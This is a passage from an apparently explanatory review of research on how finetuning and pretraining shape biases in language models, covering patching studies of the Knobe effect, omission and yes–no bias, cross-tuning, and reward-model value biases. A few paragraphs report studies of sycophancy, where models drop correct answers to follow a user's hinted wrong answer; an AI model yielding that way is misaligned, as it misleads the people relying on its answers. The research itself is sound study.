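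The low effect at layer 11 doesn't fit well with the idea that the bias sits in mid-to-late layers. If Llama's layers 14 to 18 produced the bias and their contributions added up, a patch after layer 11 would leave the full 1.60, because all of those layers would still be finetuned. If the bias were spread equally over all layers, the patch would still leave 21 × 0.05 = 1.05, which doesn't fit well either. Taken at face value, the low effect means that what finetuning changed in the first eleven layers is necessary for most of the bias.

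The late layers may still matter, because their contribution may depend on what earlier layers do. For example, finetuning might cause layer 5 to mark the prompt as a question about blame, and layers 20 to 25 to raise the rating of harmful acts whenever that mark is present. A patch after layer 11 would remove the mark, so the effect would disappear even though the late layers kept their finetuned weights. In this case, editing the weights of layer 11 itself would not remove the effect.

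Zhou found this kind of dependence in similar matched pairs. Finetuned lower layers increased the effect of the finetuned upper layers by 1.25 logits in Llama-3.1-8B and by 2.53 in a later release of Mistral-7B, the largest increase in the five pairs. The prompts covered conversation, formatting and safety rather than intentions, so the numbers don't carry over directly to the Knobe effect. But they make it doubtful that the layer effects in a patching curve add up in these model families.

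### A zero can hide a constant answer

A patched model that answered 5 to every story would have a Knobe effect of zero, but it would have lost the ability to judge intentions. The paper claims instead that its patched model judges intentions without bias.

The two mean ratings after patching would help to tell these outcomes apart. If the harm rating fell to the level of the help rating, or the help rating rose to the level of the harm rating, we would know which judgement the patch changed. If both moved to the middle of the scale, a breakdown would be more likely. We would still want the spread of the ratings, and ratings for the stories about the thrown brick and the broken vase. A patched model that distinguishes those two stories but rates harmful and helpful side effects alike has lost the bias without losing its ability to judge intent.

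This is a concern in practice. The smallest effects after patching are below those of the base models, although the patch can only bring in activations from the base models. Gemma's base model has an effect of 0.51, and the patched model has one of 0.03. A model that combines layers from two others can behave unlike either of them. When Laubrock put the first 8 layers of the SFT version of Apertus under the upper layers of the base model, the combined model separated human from AI texts worse than both originals (−0.50, against −0.04 and +0.43). It also put only 39% of its probability on the two permitted answers, compared with 83% and 68% for the originals. Laubrock tracked this share throughout and excluded any condition where it fell below 30% from the statistical comparisons.

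The other reason is how exact the zeros are. As Raimondi and colleagues write the algorithm, each patched model gives one rating per story. With 40 whole-number ratings in each group, the smallest possible nonzero difference between the group means is 1/40 = 0.025, so Gemma's 0.03 would mean that the two groups' totals differed by one point. Ordinary variation between stories would usually produce a larger difference. If the ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 2, the difference between the means would have a standard error of 2 × √(2/40) = 0.45.

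A constant answer from the patched model would explain the two exact zeros more simply than chance would. Picking the best of 32 or 42 layers makes a value near zero more likely, so the zeros may still be due to chance. But if the effect varied randomly around zero, it should be negative at some layers, and the minimum would then be negative unless the researchers ignored the sign. The mean ratings after patching would settle the matter, but the paper does not report them.

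### The cost on other tasks

Raimondi and colleagues, who describe the patch as a surgical intervention, checked whether it harmed the models' other abilities by testing them on four multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Easy (school science), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Average accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in Llama, 0.2 in Mistral and 1.5 in Gemma.

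The individual scores look different.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | Finetuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama | 0.634 | 0.681 | 0.644 |
| MMLU | Mistral | 0.595 | 0.534 | 0.593 |
| MMLU | Gemma | 0.690 | 0.719 | 0.697 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama | 0.451 | 0.541 | 0.534 |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral | 0.426 | 0.559 | 0.461 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma | 0.454 | 0.602 | 0.554 |

On MMLU, the patched models score almost the same as the base models. The patch reverses about 80% of the change from finetuning in Llama, 96% in Mistral and 79% in Gemma. Finetuning had lowered Mistral's score, so the patch raises it. On TruthfulQA, the patch lowers Mistral's score by almost ten points, about three quarters of what it had gained from finetuning, and Llama's by less than one point. Mistral's average score barely changes because its gains on MMLU and HellaSwag nearly cancel its loss on TruthfulQA.

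One would expect this from a model whose lower layers come from the base model. The patch reverses a good deal of the finetuning, including the Knobe effect. The benchmarks are also poorly suited to detecting the damage. Replacing the finetuned Mistral with its base model altogether would lower the same average by only 0.35 points, even though it would undo all of the finetuning and not just the Knobe effect. Testing whether the patched models still follow instructions, or still refuse dangerous requests, would better show what the intervention damages.

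It is also unclear whether the benchmark scores come from the same patches that reduced the Knobe effect to zero. The paper describes the remaining effect as low at layers 11, 15 and 19, but doesn't say that it is lowest there. If the minimum is at a later layer, the patch that fully removes the bias replaces more of the finetuned model and could lower benchmark scores further.

### Tests that would locate the bias better

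An obvious addition is to reverse the patch and insert the finetuned model's activations into the base model. If the Knobe effect appears once the first 15 layers come from the finetuned model, those layers are sufficient to produce it, even with the base model's upper layers on top. The result of patching after the last layer is also known in advance, because this gives the finetuned model with the base model's readout. It is again more informative to look at how the effect rises from layer to layer, and whether the two directions agree.

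Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, ran a test of this kind on Llama-3.2-1B with 80 pairs of answers, where people had preferred one answer in each pair. Inserting the finetuned model's activations into the base model made it favor the preferred answers more. The effect was mostly in the middle layers, with very little in the early and late ones. Chaudhury also inserted the base model's activations into the finetuned model and, as controls, inserted random activations and the model's own activations.

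The weak effect in the late layers is odd, though. If the patch replaces the whole residual stream, patching at the last layer makes the base model the same as the finetuned one except for the readout, so it should transfer the full difference between them. If it transfers little, the two models hardly differ on this measure, and the peak in the middle layers reflects behavior that neither model shows on its own.

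Patching smaller parts of the model would test the claim about particular layers more directly. In the 32-layer example, one could replace only what layer 16 adds to the residual stream. This would remove 0.32 of the effect if layers 14 to 18 write the bias, but only 0.05 if all layers do, so a single patch would distinguish the two cases. One could patch the outputs of single attention heads and MLP blocks in the same way.

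A part's contribution still depends on the input it receives from earlier layers. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a part can look important because it gathers or amplifies earlier signals, even if it learned nothing new in training. They therefore transplant weights instead of activations, moving a single attention head or MLP neuron from the finetuned model into the base model and giving both models the same prompt. For instruction following, they found likely sources in the early layers, heads in the middle layers that collect their signals, and later parts that turn the result into an answer. If the Knobe effect worked in a similar way, it would not be surprising to find both large differences in late layers and a patch that already works at layer 11.

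One could also limit the patch to part of the prompt. When Laubrock exchanged activations for the judgement of human and AI texts, exchanging them at the text's tokens made no difference from layer 14 onward, whereas exchanging them at the tokens after the text transferred the change. For the Knobe effect, one could insert the base model's activations only at the story's tokens in one run and only at the question's tokens in another. That would help to show whether finetuning changed how the model processes the story about Bill and the gadget or how it answers a question about him.

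Any of these tests needs controls for the choice of layer. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) scanned eight layers on 128 calibration questions, fixed one layer for each position tested, and only then patched it on 512 other questions. It compared the result with random changes of the same size and with replacing an activation with its own value. Following this procedure for the Knobe effect, one could choose the layer on half of the stories and measure the remaining bias on the other half. Patching randomly chosen layers would show whether the selected layer reduces the bias more than others do, and random changes of equal size would show whether any disturbance of the model reduces it.

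The latest version of the paper by Raimondi and colleagues has no reverse patch or control with random layers, and it leaves attention heads and neurons to future work. It also doesn't give the two mean ratings after patching, although the algorithm calculates both before subtracting one from the other.

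## Omission bias and the habit of answering no

A second research team compared base and finetuned models on biases other than the Knobe effect and also traced them to finetuning. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to people and chat models. The models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did, and most leaned towards "no" however the researchers phrased the question.

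Psychologists call the preference for doing nothing omission bias. People tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm that someone allows. In *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, Yeung combined 21 samples from 13 articles and estimated the effect at 0.80 standard deviations, which is large. The tendency to answer "no" is called yes–no bias. It is more surprising than omission bias because survey researchers usually worry that people will agree with whatever a question proposes.

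### Telling the two biases apart

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of being on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. If a model is asked whether you should leave the call to help, "no" could reflect a preference for inaction, a habit of answering "no" or a judgment that the call matters more. If the question is whether you should stay on the call rather than help, "no" means leaving, so a model that answers "no" to both questions contradicts itself. A model that preferred inaction would answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second.

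A model biased toward inaction would stay on the call, but so would a model that gave more weight to the call. To tell the two apart, we need a version in which helping is the default, such as one where the call hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate.

| Question | Answer if the model favours helping | Answer if it favours inaction | Answer if it says "no" by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
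| On the call: do you leave to help? | yes | no | no |
| On the call: do you stay rather than help? | no | yes | no |
| With your roommate: do you go to the call? | no | no | no |
| With your roommate: do you stay with her? | yes | yes | no |

A test that leaves out some of these questions can mistake a habit of answering "no" for omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses only questions in which "yes" means acting. In one of its dilemmas, a driver has hit a deer and a friend could end its suffering. In one version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says to, and in the other, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. "No" means the driver does nothing in both versions, so Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias. But a model that answered "no" to every question would also get the maximum score.

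This matters for at least one of their eight models. On 218 pairs of questions, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B said "no" twice in 49% of pairs, "yes" twice in 5%, and favoured the same outcome both times in 46%, so about 72% of its answers were "no". A coin weighted to come up "no" 72% of the time would produce 52%, 8% and 40%, so the model's answers were hardly more consistent than the coin's. The 70B version favoured the same outcome in 84% of pairs, far more than any coin would. Lee and colleagues had selected contentious dilemmas, and on the dilemmas they left out, the models said "no" twice much less often.

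### Three studies of people and chat models

In Study 1, Cheung and colleagues recruited 285 people from a representative US sample and tested four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (2025) describes the materials as thirteen moral dilemmas, on topics such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and nine collective action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, for instance when people have to save water in a drought.

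In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not the action would break a moral rule. Strict rule-following would not explain this, because it should make a model cautious only when acting breaks a rule. In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people.

In Study 2, the models and 474 new participants answered reworded but logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The models again showed omission bias, and the rewording revealed the yes–no bias. Study 3 had 491 participants and used everyday problems adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. On these problems, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models, according to 404 Media.

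404 Media also gives figures for questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job that you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it didn't. These figures suggest that the models are more altruistic than people and also prefer inaction, and that the two preferences are about equally strong, so they cancel when helping requires action and add up when it doesn't. Greater altruism alone would have made both figures high, and a preference for inaction alone would have pushed the first well below half. Testing only one kind of question would therefore make the models look either much like people or almost always altruistic.

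Lee and colleagues object that thirteen paired dilemmas and a few model families are too few for reliable estimates of individual models. That is a fair objection to ranking the four models, but it is less of a problem for the claim that chat models have these biases at all, since both biases appeared again in new material, the Reddit problems.

### Base Llama, chat Llama and Centaur

To find the source of the biases, Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version and Centaur. Centaur is Llama-3.1-70B finetuned to predict human behaviour, using about 10 million responses from people in 160 psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases probably arise from finetuning models to be chatbots.

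Centaur is finetuned but doesn't have the biases, so finetuning alone doesn't produce them. This suggests that the cause is something particular to chat finetuning. If only the base and chat versions were compared, the base model might lack the biases because it wasn't doing the task. This is less of a concern with Centaur, because its training consisted of answering experimenters' questions.

Maier's explanation is that the company trained the model towards what it and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. This seems plausible, because a rater may well prefer a cautious "no" over a "yes" to some drastic step. A rater who sees only one wording of a dilemma also cannot notice that the model contradicts itself when the question is worded the other way.

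Still, Centaur's training differed from chat finetuning in method as well as content. Centaur learned to reproduce recorded human choices, which is close to supervised finetuning, whereas Meta also used preference optimisation for the chat version. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the content of the chat examples or the preference optimisation is responsible.

Centaur is also an odd control for omission bias, because people have this bias and a model that imitates them well should have it about as strongly. If Centaur has none, it may not imitate people well on these dilemmas. Dolan reports the comparison without effect sizes, so it is unclear whether Centaur's omission bias is as strong as people's or absent.

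Earlier work gives another reason not to generalise from Centaur to all finetuning. Kiehne, Ljapunov and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Effects of Learning Downstream Tasks on Moral Bias*, measured how far models agreed with explicitly codified norms before and after finetuning on ordinary language tasks. They report that finetuning could weaken or strengthen a moral bias the model already had, even when the finetuning data contained opposing views. It could also make the model so sensitive to wording that slight changes to the input produced contradictory answers. So finetuning can disturb a model's moral answers even when it isn't meant to produce a polite chatbot. A bias that finetuning strengthens must also have been there before, which fits with later experiments that swap finetuning data between base models and point to pretraining as the source.

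### How much depends on the answer format

The yes/no bias may have little to do with morality. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models also favoured "no" on other kinds of questions, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. Replacing a neutral choice between A and B with a yes/no question in English raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. If the bias is this general, a search for the layers behind it may find the parts of the network that select answer words rather than any that process moral considerations.

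In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer models on twenty dilemmas, some from Cheung and colleagues, and separated several habits that a yes/no question mixes together. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Huang varied which word the prompt listed first and attributed 70 of those points to the answer word and 21 to its position. When the answers were A and B instead, the model had no clear preference for approving or rejecting what the question proposed.

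GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had the opposite profile. Its ordinary yes–no gap was only 8 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. But when the answers were A and B, it tended strongly to approve whatever the question proposed, scoring 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. In a yes/no question, a tendency to avoid the word "yes" might cancel this one out. A small yes–no gap is therefore weak evidence that a model answers consistently.

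Huang's analysis also raises a problem for comparing base and finetuned models. It describes the chance that a model endorses a course of action as

p = σ((θ ± m) / s),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ is how strongly the model favours that course when it rates the options on a scale, m is the push from the wording, and s is how gradually its answers shift from one option to the other. The sign of m depends on the wording.

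Suppose the model is undecided on a dilemma, so that θ = 0, and m = 0.2. A decisive model with s = 0.1 endorses the course 88% of the time in one wording and 12% in the other, a gap of 76 points. A hesitant model with s = 1 goes from 55% to 45%, a gap of only 10 points, even though m is the same. Huang's fitted values of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, so differences of this size are realistic. Base Llama could have the same m as the chat version but give less decisive answers. In that case, finetuning would have made an existing bias visible without adding to it. Researchers could estimate m and s separately if they collected graded ratings as well as yes/no answers from both models.

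The labels on answer options can matter as much as the words "yes" and "no". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated a study in which models decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2". Changing these labels to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all of the moral preferences of Llama-2-7B-chat. The original study had also distributed the outcomes unevenly between the two labels, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favour larger groups over smaller ones, and pets over humans, about three times in four.

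Oh and Demberg balanced the data and tested more models, including two finetuned checkpoints of the open model OLMo. The checkpoint from after supervised finetuning chose "Case 2" 99.04% of the time, and the one from after preference optimisation chose it 95.79% of the time. If the first checkpoint were compared with a base model that picked the two labels equally often, finetuning would appear, on the original, unbalanced data, to have given the model a whole set of moral preferences, even though it had only taught the model to say "Case 2".

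The chat version of Llama-3.1-70B was the most consistent of the four models that Oh and Demberg tested across sixteen prompt formats, yet it gave the same answer in all sixteen for only 12.61% of dilemmas. Some of this inconsistency is random, because the models sampled their answers and could have answered differently on a second run of the same prompt. It also varied with the subject of the dilemma. Oh and Demberg compared answers to three versions of a prompt at a time and counted any disagreement as a flip, so random answers would flip 75% of the time. Llama's flip rate was close to that, at 70%, when the groups differed only in gender, but it was 16% when the choice was between humans and pets. Huang similarly found that the wording of yes/no questions mattered most on dilemmas where a model was almost evenly split between the two answers.

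A fair comparison of a base model with its finetuned version would therefore vary the answer words, labels and order in the same way for both and average the results. But a model that always picks "Case 2" would still look unbiased after averaging. Oh and Demberg dealt with this problem by adding choices that are not dilemmas, where one outcome kills people and the other spares them. The models did well on these across different prompts, so their inconsistency on the dilemmas wasn't simply a failure to follow the instructions. Running the same check on base Llama would make Study 4 much easier to interpret.

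## Swapping finetuning data between base models

The studies of the Knobe effect and omission bias both found little bias in base models and much more after finetuning. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used classic psychology experiments to test for biases with no moral content, and found that finetuned versions of GPT-3, T5 and Mistral were mostly more biased than the base versions. Three of its four authors later ran a larger experiment and concluded that such biases come mainly from pretraining. That experiment is the strongest evidence for pretraining so far, but it is better evidence about which biases a model ends up with than about how large they are.

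### Biases that appear after finetuning

One of the biases in the first study is the certainty effect. People offered a sure $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000 tend to take the sure money, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When both chances are divided by four, to 25% and 20%, they tend to choose the larger prize. A model's bias score is how often it picks the $3,000 option when that option is certain, minus how often it picks it when the chance is 25%. A model that picks it 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second scores 0.20. A negative score means a bias in the opposite direction to people's.

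Another is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is an invalid argument with a true conclusion, and people often accept it. The researchers compared answers to arguments like this with answers to ones of the same form about made-up things such as zints. One score measures how much more readily the model accepts valid arguments when the conclusion is believable, and the other measures how much more readily it rejects invalid arguments when the conclusion is unbelievable.

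Mistral's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after finetuning. GPT-3's score rose from 0.00 to 0.24 in one finetuned version, and to 0.67 in a later one that OpenAI had also trained with human feedback. The researchers concluded that finetuning introduces or amplifies these biases.

As with the Knobe effect, the base models may not have been doing the task. They tended to reply with more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the permitted answers instead. Even then, in a test about consumer choices, the original GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time. The researchers then put a few unrelated choices before the question, such as one between a white and a black shirt. With these examples, the base version of Mistral scored 0.31 on the certainty effect, slightly more than the finetuned version did without them. So this model already had the bias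 before finetuning, but showed it only after seeing examples of the format. The other base models still scored low with the examples, so misunderstanding the format can't explain all of the results.

### Cross-tuning

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) distinguishes between latent and observed bias. A latent bias is a pattern a model acquired in pretraining, whether or not it appears in the model's answers. Observed bias is what a test of those answers measures.

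To find out where a model's biases come from, they needed two models that had ended up with different ones. They chose OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's T5-11B. These are their scores before and after their developers' own finetuning:

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo finetuned | T5 base | T5 finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
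| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

For the first two biases, the finetuned models went in opposite directions. This could be due to the base models or to the finetuning data. The developers had finetuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which consists of single questions and answers from more than 1,000 language tasks.

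Itzhak and colleagues separated the two explanations by finetuning each base model on both Tulu-2 and Flan, a method they call cross-tuning. The two models trained on Flan should resemble each other if the data cause the biases, while the two versions of T5 should resemble each other if the base model does. They trained twelve models, using three random seeds for each of the four combinations. The seed affects the order of the examples and the starting values of the new weights.

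They then scored every model on 32 biases. Two were the certainty effect and belief bias for valid arguments. The other 30 came from an existing benchmark of management decisions, with 200 scenarios for each bias and five variants of each scenario. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model plays a quality assurance manager and decides what percentage of the testing equipment to devote to a new procedure. A second version of the prompt begins with the question of whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If the model answers 50% without this question and 70% with it, the score is the difference divided by the larger answer, 20/70 = 0.29.

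### Comparing patterns of bias

Each model now has a list of 32 scores, which Itzhak and colleagues call its bias vector. Two models have similar patterns if their vectors are close together. Here is an invented example with only two biases:

| Invented model | Framing effect | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Base A, dataset 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Base A, dataset 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Base B, dataset 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
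| Base B, dataset 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The silhouette score measures how well a proposed grouping fits. For each model, let *a* be its average distance from the other models in its own group and *b* its average distance from the models in the other group. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the silhouette score is the average of s over all the models. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, about 0 when they overlap, and negative when most models are closer to the other group.

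If we group the invented models by base, the first is 0.1 away from the other model built on A, and 0.5 and 0.58 away from the two built on B, so a is 0.1, b is 0.54 and s is about 0.8. The average silhouette score over all four models is 0.80. If we group them by dataset, the first model is 0.5 away from its partner but only 0.34 away from the other group on average, and the average score over all four models is −0.40. In this example, the base model clearly matters more than the dataset.

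The real results point in the same direction but are much weaker. Itzhak and colleagues calculated the scores once with the 32 biases and once with 6,000 scenario scores (200 for each of the 30 management biases). They also tested six models that other developers had finetuned from Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations.

| Comparison | Grouped by base model | Grouped by finetuning data | Random groups |
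|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo and T5, 32 biases | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| OLMo and T5, scenarios | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| Llama-2 and Mistral, scenarios | 0.096 | 0.014 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by base model worked better than grouping them by finetuning data in every comparison. Grouping by data did significantly better than chance in the comparison of scenarios, but not in the comparison of 32 biases. A clustering algorithm given no labels also split the OLMo and T5 models by base model, with two exceptions.

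But a silhouette score of 0.104 means the groups overlap a lot. Models with the same base were on average only 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base. For models with the same finetuning data, the figure was 4%.

One reason for the overlap is noise. In the three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2, the scores for a given bias had an average standard deviation of about 0.10 between seeds. The biases, averaged over the seeds and ignoring their signs, had an average size of about 0.11. Status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, is the listed bias most like omission bias. Its scores in these models were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, so someone who had trained only one of them could have reported a strong bias in either direction.

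### Which bias, and how much of it

The clearest result concerns belief bias for valid arguments. All six OLMo models had negative scores, between −0.06 and −0.31, and all six T5 models had positive ones, between 0.06 and 0.11. Swapping the datasets did not change the direction in a single model. (For the certainty effect, the direction was much less consistent.)

But neither base model showed much of this bias before finetuning (OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03). So the base model determined the direction of the bias, but the bias appeared only after finetuning.

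The clustering test can't detect this kind of change because it compares finetuned models only with each other. Suppose both invented base models scored 0 on framing and anchoring before finetuning. Finetuning would then have raised the framing effect in A from 0 to 0.5 and anchoring in B from 0 to 0.4 or more, but the silhouette score for grouping by base would still be 0.80. A developer would have good reason to blame finetuning for A's framing effect, since the model didn't show the effect without it.

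This is why the results don't contradict those for the Knobe effect, which are about its size. A base model that has no Knobe effect itself might still determine how large an effect finetuning produces.

Itzhak and colleagues go further on their project page, writing that biases are "surfaced, not introduced, by finetuning". Cross-tuning alone can't establish this, because two base models might learn different things from the same examples even if neither had the bias beforehand. To show that a bias was latent, researchers have to find it in the base model.

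Two papers on a different bias show how much the choice of test matters. Models often give up a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five matched pairs of base and finetuned models on the same prompts. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B switched to the wrong answer in 11 cases and the finetuned version in about 5,950. Three other pairs gave similar results, and the researchers concluded that the weakness comes largely from finetuning.

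Three months later, three of the same researchers came to a different conclusion in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). Most of the base models they tested rarely answer correctly when a prompt is in chat format, so there are few correct answers for a hint to change. In plain text, which both the base and finetuned versions can process, the base models often followed the hints. Testing in chat format had suggested that finetuning increased the bias in four models, but in plain text the increase disappeared or reversed in three of them.

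After finetuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B followed hints in chat format at least as often as a model finetuned on 939,000 examples. The eight attention heads that mattered most in Meta's finetuned Llama also mattered in this model. Resetting their outputs to what they would have been without the hint undid 54% to 73% of the switched answers, while resetting random heads undid at most 3%. The 200 examples can hardly have taught the model to follow hints, so it makes sense to call this bias latent in the base model.

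Finetuning still affects the size of the bias. Meta and the Allen Institute both finetuned Llama-3.1-8B, and a hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 0.15 less in Meta's version than in the Allen Institute's. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) also reports that when predicting people's views, finetuned models made larger systematic errors than base models of the same size but varied much less in their predictions.

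Nobody has run the equivalent tests for a moral bias. Hints in multiple-choice questions are convenient to test because the right answer is known, and a base model can show that it understands the question by answering correctly.

### What else separates the base models

OLMo and T5 differ in more than their pretraining text. OLMo was trained to predict the next word, as most current models are. T5 is larger, has one network that processes the prompt and another that generates the answer, and was trained to fill in missing pieces of text. Any of these differences could explain the different patterns of bias, so "pretraining" here refers to everything about how the base model was designed and trained.

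The comparison between Llama-2 and Mistral is useful because the two models have similar architectures and the same size. However, all three Mistral models came from one source, and the Llama models came from two others. Grouping the six models by base therefore also groups them by finetuning team, and each team has its own methods. Six models are also too few for a significance test. There are only ten ways to divide them into two groups of three, so even the best grouping would occur by chance one time in ten.

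In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied only the text. They studied social stereotypes with pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". The bias score is how often a model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability, so 50% means no preference. The test works on base models because it doesn't require following instructions.

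Twenty-five models that differed only in their pretraining text showed broadly similar patterns of bias. For example, models trained on different mixtures of two large text collections all scored between 61.0% and 63.5% overall on one benchmark. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed roughly level through supervised finetuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

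Pretraining matters a great deal for stereotypes, but the choice of text matters less than one might expect. Perhaps stereotypes are so common in writing that models learn them from any large collection. If the same is true of other biases, the differences between OLMo and T5 may come more from architecture or training method than from their pretraining text. But the sentence test only measures the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, which is what pretraining trains. Finetuning may still change how an assistant answers a question about Italians.

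The finetuning method may also have affected the result. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices that it adds to them. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Lighter finetuning might change the base model less and so favour pretraining in the comparison. Their models achieved at least 85% of the original improvement on MMLU but did not reproduce the biases as well. The fully finetuned T5 scored 0.50 on belief bias for valid arguments, 0.90 on favouring one's own group and 0.86 on status quo bias, while the three LoRA versions trained on Flan averaged 0.10, 0.19 and 0.19. Sometimes the LoRA models had the stronger bias. OLMo scored −0.01 on the endowment effect (overvaluing what one owns) after full finetuning and −0.55 with LoRA. Across all the biases, the correlation between the original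 models and the LoRA averages was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. It is somewhat reassuring that the Llama-2 and Mistral models, which were fully finetuned, gave the same ordering.

Both datasets were also for supervised finetuning. The experiment therefore can't tell us whether preference optimisation would override the base model.

Few of the 32 biases are moral. Stereotyping and favouring one's own group come closest, while most of the others concern things like budgets, forecasts and investments. The list includes neither the Knobe effect nor omission bias. Moral biases may follow the base model in the same way, but this is only a reasonable guess.

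### Reward models that prefer freedom or love

Reward models, which developers use to score answers in preference optimisation, provide better evidence on values. A reward model usually starts as a language model, which developers then train on pairs of answers to give higher scores to the ones people preferred. Ideally, its values would come from those people.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. The models scored a long list of words as answers to 54 versions of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure agency (individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family").

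The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, and they reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. These preferences are relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. For the Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

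A second dictionary covers explicitly moral words. When asked about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the result for care reversed as expected when the question was about the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both questions, so they may favor words such as "obedience" regardless of what is asked.

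### Tracing the preference to the base model

To find the source, Christian and colleagues tested the underlying language models. They ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability that the finetuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave them as answers. Agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words in Gemma, and the pattern again reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The base versions, before either company's finetuning, showed the same pattern. The reversal suggests that the base models were responding to the question and not just favouring words they had seen more often.

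They also compared the models across their whole shared vocabulary, using a result from the theory of preference optimisation. If training raises a model's reward while penalising it for moving away from its starting point, the ideal outcome is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward),

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Taking logarithms, the reward for a word is proportional to log(new probability) − log(old probability), apart from a constant. This works for any two models. One can pretend that Llama is a finetuned version of Gemma and calculate which reward would have turned one into the other.

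In practice, rare words spoil the calculation. If a meaningless fragment has a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama, the difference in natural logarithms is 6.9. A word that goes from 5% to 40% gets only 2.1, although it changes the answers far more. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each difference by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

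with p for Gemma and q for Llama. The common word now scores 0.47 and the fragment almost nothing.

In a comparison of the finetuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on what the greatest thing ever is, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just ahead of a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of finetuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap between the two words generally grew with model size.

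### How much preference data it takes

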